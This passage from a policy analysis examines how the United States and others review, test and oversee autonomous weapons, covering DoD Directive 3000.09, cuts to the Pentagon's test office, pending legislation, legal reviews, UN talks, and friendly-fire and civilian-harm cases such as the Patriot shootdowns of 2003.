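The turret at the air base would probably need neither review. The directive exempts several groups of weapons. One group, which closely matches the turret, is operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, not people. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

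| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turret defending the air base against drones, with an operator who can stop it | No | Supervised defence of an installation against objects |
| The same turret on an uncrewed truck, defending the truck | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle against objects |
| The same turret with nobody able to intervene | Yes | No supervision |
| The same turret set to fire at people who climb the fence | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
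| Missile fired at four tanks that its crew has seen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition sent to find any tank of a given model | Yes | Chooses its own targets in an attack |
| Device that picks out enemy drones and jams their radios | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic, used against objects |

A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft keeps its exemption only if it cannot choose new targets after losing its radio link.

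There is a reasonable case for exempting guns like the Phalanx, because they seldom encounter harmless objects that behave like missiles. The case is much weaker for a turret that shoots at small, slow drones near a busy runway. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, so a weapon keeps it however high its error rate. The Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft, is used for the same kind of defense.

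A base commander should therefore not assume that senior officials have examined the turret. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

#### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review requirements in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The military could therefore field a loitering munition before its testing was finished, with lawyers basing their approval on whatever test results existed.

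It is sensible to allow waivers of some testing in emergencies, because a commander under attack may be better off with a partly tested weapon than with none. A waiver would be safer if it listed the missing tests and expired on a fixed date. The Institute for Law & AI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Secrecy about a new weapon's abilities is easy to justify, but an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many weapons the officials had approved, refused or waived in a year.

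### The revision due in September 2026

The White House memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the Pentagon had published no revised text, and there were no reliable reports that it had issued one. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

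It is therefore unknown what the revision will change. The memorandum gives it two aims that may conflict. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without specifying which barriers are unnecessary, but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a surprisingly demanding standard. Read literally, it would require the turret to perform acceptably among the port's gulls and ferries even though officials had approved it only for an air base. A more practical reading is that the turret should detect when it is outside its intended conditions and hold fire. Testers could check that by taking it to the port with an empty gun.

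The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range if money is available. Officials were to submit the test methods for review "prior to publication, where appropriate", so some may stay secret. The test methods could matter more to a tester than a new directive, particularly if they specify how many trials to run.

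CSIS researchers note that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology. But major weapons take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, so the rules could change a dozen times during a single programme. The Pentagon will have to say whether a weapon must meet the rules in force when development began or those in force when it is fielded.

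#### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Gallego (2026) rightly included semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets in that question, because a person who approves a wrong recommendation can kill a friendly pilot, just as an autonomous turret can.

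He also asked whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff assigned to analyse civilian harm. Another question was whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility of an enemy deliberately causing an accident. If an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the weapon into firing.

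In tests, an opposing team usually tries to get its drones past the turret. It should also try to make the turret shoot a friendly helicopter, for example by flying a hostile drone close behind one. Programmes might otherwise leave this test out.

### The operational test office

Congress created the operational test office after trouble with the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), the Bradley was far along in development before it had a complete test programme. It could not meet its requirements for weight, operation in water or troop capacity.

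The office's only legal power of refusal is over test plans for major programmes. Operational testing on such a programme cannot start until the director has approved the plan in writing. If the turret were a major programme and its test plan did not include gliders, the director could send the plan back.

A major programme must complete its initial operational test before full-rate production, but the law does not require it to pass. After the test, the director can only report the results. If the turret fired at three friendly helicopters in its final trial, the director would tell the defence secretary and Congress, but the secretary could still buy the turret. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, nevertheless called the director's office "the hammer", because the services know that Congress and the press read its reports.

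#### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth told the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days. By September the office had recovered to 45 posts, according to a GAO audit published on 30 June 2026 and reported in Scanlon's (2026) *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

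The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before about 90 programmes came off the list, but by Scanlon's figures it is the number afterwards, which fits the earlier totals better.) The cuts explain only part of the fall. Employees told the auditors that the Pentagon had also cancelled some programmes and merged others, and that the office had decided some no longer needed oversight.

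Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to about 3.8 after the partial recovery. These figures leave out military staff and the lost contractors, and not every civilian assesses weapons, so they are only a rough guide to each person's workload.

The biggest gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for prototypes and early fielding. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110. Its staff told auditors that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

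The gap matters for the turret because, if a service bought it through the middle tier, the test office would probably not oversee it and the directive would exempt it from senior review. That would leave the review to the service's own testers and lawyers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November memo is meant to reform how the Pentagon buys and fields counter-drone weapons, so approval for this type of weapon may also get quicker.

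#### Hegseth's case for a smaller office

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. He expected the change to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon said it would restore the office to the oversight role Congress had intended and place more trust in the services, which have their own test organisations.

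People who know the office support some of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He found its work valuable but burdensome. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, strongly opposed the cuts but accepted that the office performed many "unstated functions", such as outreach on new testing technology.

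The argument about duplication is weaker when applied to checking the services' tests, because an overseer necessarily repeats some of the work it oversees. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre would have the influence to get a fault fixed.

Most of the $300 million in savings had to come from contracts, because removing 96 posts would save that much only if each cost more than $3 million a year. The office's contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, both research centres with specialists in complex weapons. Zacharias said the office helped the services design a sample of flight tests "without breaking the budget". For an autonomous weapon, that includes working out how many friendly aircraft to fly past the gun and in what conditions.

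In November 2025 Hegseth gave a broader reason for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is persuasive when the extra risk is financial, as when the Air Force orders aircraft before it has finished testing them. Reducing operational testing saves time during acquisition but can increase operational risk, because it leaves troops to discover the faults that testers would have found.

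#### What the auditors could show

GAO found that the office had lost capacity. Its remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one area where expertise was missing. This gap matters because the Pentagon is buying drones that must survive jamming. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure space it needs for classified programmes.

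The auditors did not name any weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. They based their warning about "undocumented operational shortfalls" on what staff told them. Those staff were not neutral, because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs, but they also knew the work best.

The lack of a named case is not very reassuring, because auditors cannot count shortfalls that nobody documented, and the audit ended only 13 months after the cuts. A better measure would be the number of serious faults troops find in a weapon's first year of service. Auditors could compare weapons the office oversaw with similar ones it did not, though they would have to allow for the office's tendency to choose the most complicated programmes.

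In its letter to Congress, GAO raises the possibility of explicitly requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programmes. It also asks whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon should keep its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's. The last question is especially relevant to autonomous weapons, because testers need old recordings to check each software update and should not lose them when a contract ends.

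### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, along with standards for testing. Much of the text repeats existing policy. It matters mainly because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but would need Congress to change a law.

Liang reports that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and that the committee tries to define it by listing requirements for a weapon. An operator must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must give the people controlling it adequate monitoring data, record how it selects targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

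The last requirement fits the turret, which is connected by cable to its operator. It is difficult to apply to a loitering munition under jamming, because the operator can't take manual control without a signal. Either the rule would bar such weapons or officials would have to accept a substitute, such as an approval that expires after 30 seconds without a signal.

The committee would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most useful of these because they can reveal a problem sooner. A turret that just meets its requirement wrongly fires about once every 250 days, so one base would need years to notice that an update had made it worse. Suppose the gun swings towards a friendly aircraft ten times for every time it fires at one. Reports of near misses would then accumulate ten times as fast as reports of wrongful firings, and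 pooling them across 100 bases would speed this up further. Crews will report near misses only if they do not expect to be punished, and the repository will be hard to interpret unless it also records how many harmless objects each weapon encountered.

The text had support from both parties. It largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's draft. It also includes large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and did not set out to restrict them generally. The text's only categorical ban is on using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets.

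The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, which could help testers get a maker's simulator. It would permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that this command would get "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". Testing by future users is useful, but a command that both buys a weapon and tests it is not independent. Hegseth's own plan for such a command is moving quickly. The project's leaders intend to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December, according to Vincent.

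None of these rules was law by 8 December 2026. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill that day, and differences remained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on a repository for test data and on deputy directors for the operational test office, which lost its senior deputies in the 2025 cuts. Another section covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, a category that would include the turret. Until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, a buyer should not rely on the June rules.

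### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

The legal review is the only one that the deputy defence secretary cannot waive. Most countries must carry out such a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A country that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

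The lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether a user can aim it at a particular military target, and whether any treaty bans it. They can answer these questions for a rifle largely from its design, but for the turret they also need the testers' figures on how often it fires at civilian aircraft and under what conditions.

Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate or minimum amount of testing. Countries conduct their own reviews, which no outside body checks, and they need not publish the results. Many parties to the protocol have no known review procedure. After software updates, lawyers also have to decide when a retrained classifier counts as a new weapon. A practical rule would be to reopen the review whenever an update changes the error rates or operating envelope the lawyers relied on.

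A legal review also can't be relied on to protect against friendly fire, because the law of war has no general rule against hitting one's own side by mistake. A turret that shot only at the base's own military helicopters could pass the review, so someone other than the legal reviewers has to answer Gallego's first question.

Britain is a party to the protocol, and lawyers at its defence doctrine centre conduct its reviews. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of rules for all military AI. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess the risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

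The American Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons based on what they do, even if their software is as simple as the Phalanx's, while the British JSP 936 applies to systems that use AI, including those that are not weapons. JSP 936 therefore clearly covers a program that recommends targets to an officer, which the American directive may miss. But it might not cover an old-fashioned gun that selects targets by speed.

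Britain's exemptions are narrower than the American ones, because JSP 936 has no special route for defensive guns. But its approvers, like the three Pentagon officials, work for the organisation that wants the weapon. JSP 936 does not specify how many trials are required either. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It also says it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

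### The UN talks and the Red Cross proposal

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Its recent drafts would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and limit the rest. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

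Countries frustrated by the consensus rule have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass nonbinding resolutions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged moving towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

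The most detailed proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it proposed limiting the targets, area, duration and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene in time.

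The air base's turret could meet most of these limits. It fires at objects, stays in one place and has an operator, and the base can close its airspace during an alert. At the port, where ferries pass, the turret would break the rule about civilians even if its software worked perfectly.

It is less clear whether the turret is predictable. After 30,000 clean and varied trials, engineers could predict how often it would wrongly fire, but not explain why its neural network classified a particular object as a drone. If the Red Cross rule requires an explanation of each decision, it would ban nearly every weapon that recognises targets with a neural network. If it requires only a well-supported error rate and a clear operating envelope, it would mainly ban weapons that a good test programme should reject anyway.

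Countries that oppose a ban, including the United States, Russia and India, say that the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology they use. American diplomats add that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more precise, and that a ban written now might stop useful weapons along with dangerous ones. Britain also opposes a new binding treaty. Some American military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, and a treaty without inspections would not remove that worry. Counting drones would not be enough to verify compliance, because a software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous overnight.

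Opponents of a treaty are right that a weapon that cannot tell tanks from buses is already illegal to use where there are buses. But existing law does not specify how much evidence a government needs to conclude that a weapon can tell them apart. Under the Red Cross proposal, a government would have to understand and predict a weapon's effects before using it, so missing test results would count against the weapon. Opponents could accept that burden of proof in their own national reviews without agreeing to a treaty. They would have to set a maximum error rate for each weapon and refuse to field it until independent trials showed that it met that limit.

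## Deaths and accidents after fielding

Weapons with automatic modes have killed friendly pilots, and other armed machines have killed soldiers working beside them. The facts about each death that help in judging a new weapon are what the machine did automatically, what failed, what testers already knew, and whether more testing would probably have prevented the death. The American Patriot missile system has the fullest public record because several official bodies investigated after it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

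### The Patriot and the Tornado

The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired a missile, killing the pilot and the navigator.

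The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on many models from around the world and was broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The inquiry board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

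The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and saw little of the wider air traffic. (The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It does not mean that the machine fired by itself.)

US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that the transponder was to blame for the misidentification (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The British finding is more useful because some transponders will inevitably fail.

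The British summary says that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army. Both sources say that the Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

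More tests of the classifier would have added little to what the Army already knew. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. The Army did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that testers had identified the specific danger of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

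The Army assumed that operators could compensate for the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley it never checked this during testing. A trial with ordinary crews and a few friendly aircraft whose transponders were not working would probably have shown that the operators could not.

### The Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

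*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

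In this case the machine both picked the target and fired, and the officer did not realise that he had given it permission. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. He has a good argument, because the officer would have had to work out very quickly that an order to prepare had started an attack.

The false track appeared because several Patriot radars were operating close together and following the same aircraft. Ding considers this interaction relatively unpredictable and hard to uncover during development. A trial with only one battery could not have revealed it, however long it ran. The standby procedure, which crews had improvised within ten days, would have been much easier to check. One rehearsal with dummy missiles and an artificial track would probably have shown them that switching to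 "ready" would cause the system to fire.

### The Patriot's error rate

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, flown among about 60 Patriot units. The two shootdowns give very different error rates depending on the denominator.

| Two shootdowns out of | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements by American Patriots | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
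| 2.5 million possible sightings, if all 60 units saw every sortie | 1 in 1.2 million |

The Patriot's error rate per sortie was lower than the 1 in 10,000 allowed for the air base's turret. Yet nearly a fifth of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. That share was so high because only nine hostile missiles came within its defended areas that month.

Two events are also too few for a precise estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 170,000 and 1 in 5,700 sorties. To show in advance that the rate was below 1 in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a wrongful engagement. Operational tests still revealed the misclassification, probably because testers set up awkward cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

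The Defense Science Board said the military's encrypted identification system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

### What the Army changed

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the setting as a step back from fully automated operation. The Army also changed the software and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

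These changes helped less than hoped. In a 2006 operational trial of upgraded software, Hawley's team found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, were "still all-too-frequent". He writes that the request to release the software to units mostly ignored the crews' problems. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

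Hawley has a stake in this question, because he warned in 1992 against relying on the Patriot's automatic mode and the Army ignored him. But Michael Gilmore, the head of the operational test office, reached a similar conclusion about a later trial, writing that the Patriot needed operator expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard".

Ding traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon bought software, with a fixed specification at the start and little feedback from users until the end. By the time crews could show that they were unable to supervise the automatic mode, changing the basic design was too expensive. He picked only a few cases, all American, so they do not prove that early feedback prevents accidents in general, but they do support GAO's argument for earlier testing.

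### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 a computerised 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured about 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. People sometimes cite this as a robot killing its crew, and an early MountainRunner blog post, *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, used similar words.

Accounts differed from the start. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a gun that swung wildly until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. Four days after the accident, defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). These accounts cannot both be right, because the gun would have had to fire 4,000 rounds a second to empty both magazines in that time.

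In January 2008 Lekota announced that a military board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure where the selector lever for the gun's hand motor meets the traversing mechanism, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police also blamed a mechanical error and ruled out a software fault. If the board and the police are right, the Lohatla accident does not belong in a count of accidents caused by autonomy.

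An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, disputed the explanation. He pointed out that the gun also had fixed safety pins to limit where it could fire, so a broken pin did not seem to fully explain the accident (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha report*). Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reports that the board had finished its report by mid-January, but the ministry had not published it. The MountainRunner post also quotes a suspicion that year-by-year funding had led to shortcuts in qualifying the gun's upgrades, but this is a guess that the official findings do not support.

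The accident happened immediately after technicians repaired the gun, on the first day that these soldiers used live ammunition. Swinging the repaired gun through its full arc with dummy rounds might have exposed the fault. But a weakened part can survive one check and break on the next movement, so we can't say that more testing would probably have caught it. The eight guns stood in a line 20 metres apart, which left neighbouring crews very exposed to any fault that swung a loaded barrel sideways.

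### The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks selected the target in the last stretch of flight. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. The New York Times broke the story, and the fullest other account in English is The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

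Ukrainian specialists say that such drones are autonomous because the wreckage contained small Nvidia computers but no antennas for remote control. They also found unencrypted data, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object for the software to attack. This is good physical evidence, but it comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The other news articles repeat the New York Times report, so they do not independently confirm it.

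*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. They were not necessarily the first in any war, since the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya is still open. The drone might also be only semi-autonomous under the American definition, because people selected the petrol station and its tanks may count as a "specific target group".

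The drone steered badly. As far as the reports show, its software did not mistake a civilian for a soldier. Experts called the system experimental, and no public source describes how Russia had tested it. A few test flights among buildings would probably have revealed the steering problem. But a drone that steered better would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, and could easily have killed more people. The greater danger to civilians came from the choice of target, which testing could not have made safe.

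### Known faults and untested weapons

On 25 September 2026 an Israeli Atalef attack drone landed inside an army outpost in northern Gaza and exploded, killing two soldiers who were operating it. The Israeli broadcaster N12, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures*, reported that Atalefs had failed to detonate at least seven times before. In three more incidents, in 2025, the drones exploded while soldiers were examining them.

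Nothing in these reports suggests that software chose a target or caused the explosion, so the Atalef explosion should not count as an autonomy accident either. It is relevant because the army kept using a weapon with a recorded problem. After the earlier incidents, an engineering unit told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen drone, which is sensible advice but does not help operators when a live one comes down beside them.

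Ten incidents in service had already shown the danger before the deaths. Two days after the deaths, the army was still investigating the cause, which may differ from those of the earlier incidents. If the fuze was at fault, a reliable disarming mechanism would be a better remedy than a rule about fallen drones.

The US Navy hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo before the Second World War. Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy had almost never fired one with a live warhead at a real hull. In combat the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder went off early or not at all, and its contact exploder often failed on a square hit. Practice shots had used a lighter dummy warhead, which concealed the depth fault. Submariners demonstrated that fault in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net. Each fault had hidden another, and the Navy did not correct them all until late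 1943. Firing a few more torpedoes in tests would very probably have caught these faults.

### Software that recommends targets

None of these accidents involved software that gives an officer a list of buildings or vehicles to attack, while other people plan the strike and fire. After a wrongful strike based on such a list, investigators would need to ask how old the data were, how long the officer spent on each entry, and how many entries the officer rejected. The Tornado's loss is the nearest comparison, because the crew that shot it down relied on a label from software. That crew had a minute at most to decide, whereas an officer choosing a building may have hours.

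Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in 2026. They feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this "may have resulted in faulty AI-assisted military operations". The letter does not establish that AI caused any particular wrongful strike, and it is not evidence about weapons that fire by themselves.

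### How the harm happens

Both automated weapons and people have caused friendly fire. Days after the Tornado's loss, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some systemic, and does not show that an automatic mode was responsible. Judging an autonomous weapon fairly would mean comparing it with a crew facing the same traffic, but nobody has published the figures needed to do this.

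The worst misidentification of civilians in these sources was also a human error. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. Ding blames the crew and also the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had pushed for the display to show the rate of change.

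Ding also cites government auditors, who found that crews in tests of this combat system could guess when a threat would appear and roughly from which direction. Tests with surprise airliners might have exposed the display problem. None of the cases documents an autonomous weapon mistaking a civilian for a military target. Such a mistake remains a prediction, though a very plausible one given the errors target recognisers make in tests.

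The danger to handlers is well established. The Lohatla and Atalef accidents killed soldiers on the weapon's own side, and V-BAT propellers injured two officials. Handlers spend more time near a weapon than anyone else, including during repairs, when its safety devices may not be working. Autonomy could add to the danger because a machine can start moving when nobody has touched it, but these accidents are not evidence of this.

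Copies of a weapon also share its faults. In Iraq, the broad definition of an anti-radiation missile was a generic setting in the Patriot's computer, so any battery the Tornado approached would probably have made the same mistake. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) predicts similar errors in newer weapons, where the misclassification lies in training data and model weights and is much harder to find. No public inquiry has yet traced a death to such an error.

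A suspected shared fault can put every weapon of the same type out of use before anyone finds the cause. After the Lohatla accident, a soldiers' union demanded that the South African military withdraw all similar weapons until independent experts had checked them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). Israel grounded all its attack drones for 48 hours after the Atalef deaths. A base that relied on one type of turret would have no automatic defence against drones during such a pause, so it needs a second way to stop them.

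Retaliation has occurred on a small scale between friendly forces. On 25 March 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Retaliation by another country after an unintended strike is still only a prediction, but the worry is reasonable because a government that has just lost a ship or an airliner cannot easily tell whether the strike was accidental or ordered. The side that fired would have to release its logs quickly to be believed, and it would be reluctant to reveal how its weapon chooses targets.

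The Patriot also lost the trust of the people it was protecting. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. Pilots had reason to worry, since the radars often locked on to their aircraft. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get such approval against a ballistic missile. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

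Ukraine's security service, by contrast, gave up on the Altius because it often missed. In both cases, weapons that governments had rushed or trusted too readily did less than their buyers had paid for. A safety failure can thus deprive a commander of the protection that early fielding was meant to provide.

### Why nobody can give an accident rate

Even the Patriot's public record has gaps. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and so are the Army inquiries that Hawley quotes. The American report on White's death took more than 20 months to appear, according to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. The Public Accounts Committee found that trouble getting American technical data in a usable format helped to delay the British inquiry, even though the two countries were allies and the US Army was co-operating.

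Sources also disagree on basic figures. Ding counts 12 Patriot engagements and Hawley counts 11, apparently because Ding includes the encounter with the F-16. Estimates of how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado differ by a factor of at least six, which matters a great deal when designing a supervised weapon.

Public databases do not supply the missing information. *Incident 445* in the AI Incident Database covers White's death using four reports. It incorrectly lists the Navy, rather than the Army, as the Patriot's operator, and describes an operator firing after the system misidentified the aircraft. According to Hawley, a launcher fired automatically after an order that was not meant as permission to fire. A researcher who counted this entry as a human decision would misclassify the accident.

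The deaths that become public are also not a representative sample. A missing friendly pilot prompts an inquiry, with wreckage, witnesses and a family asking questions, but a civilian's death behind enemy lines may not. If the computer in Zaporizhzhia had burned, the three deaths there might have been attributed to an ordinary drone strike.

The main gap in the evidence is how often these weapons have been used. Israel has not said how many Atalefs it has launched. Seven failures to detonate would be a rate of 7 percent in 100 launches but 0.07 percent in 10,000. Russia has not said how many drones of the kind used in Zaporizhzhia it has sent. The Senate committee's proposed repository would also need usage figures, including hours in automatic mode, because a weapon with no reported accidents might be very safe or might hardly have been used.

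## Fielding a partly tested weapon in wartime

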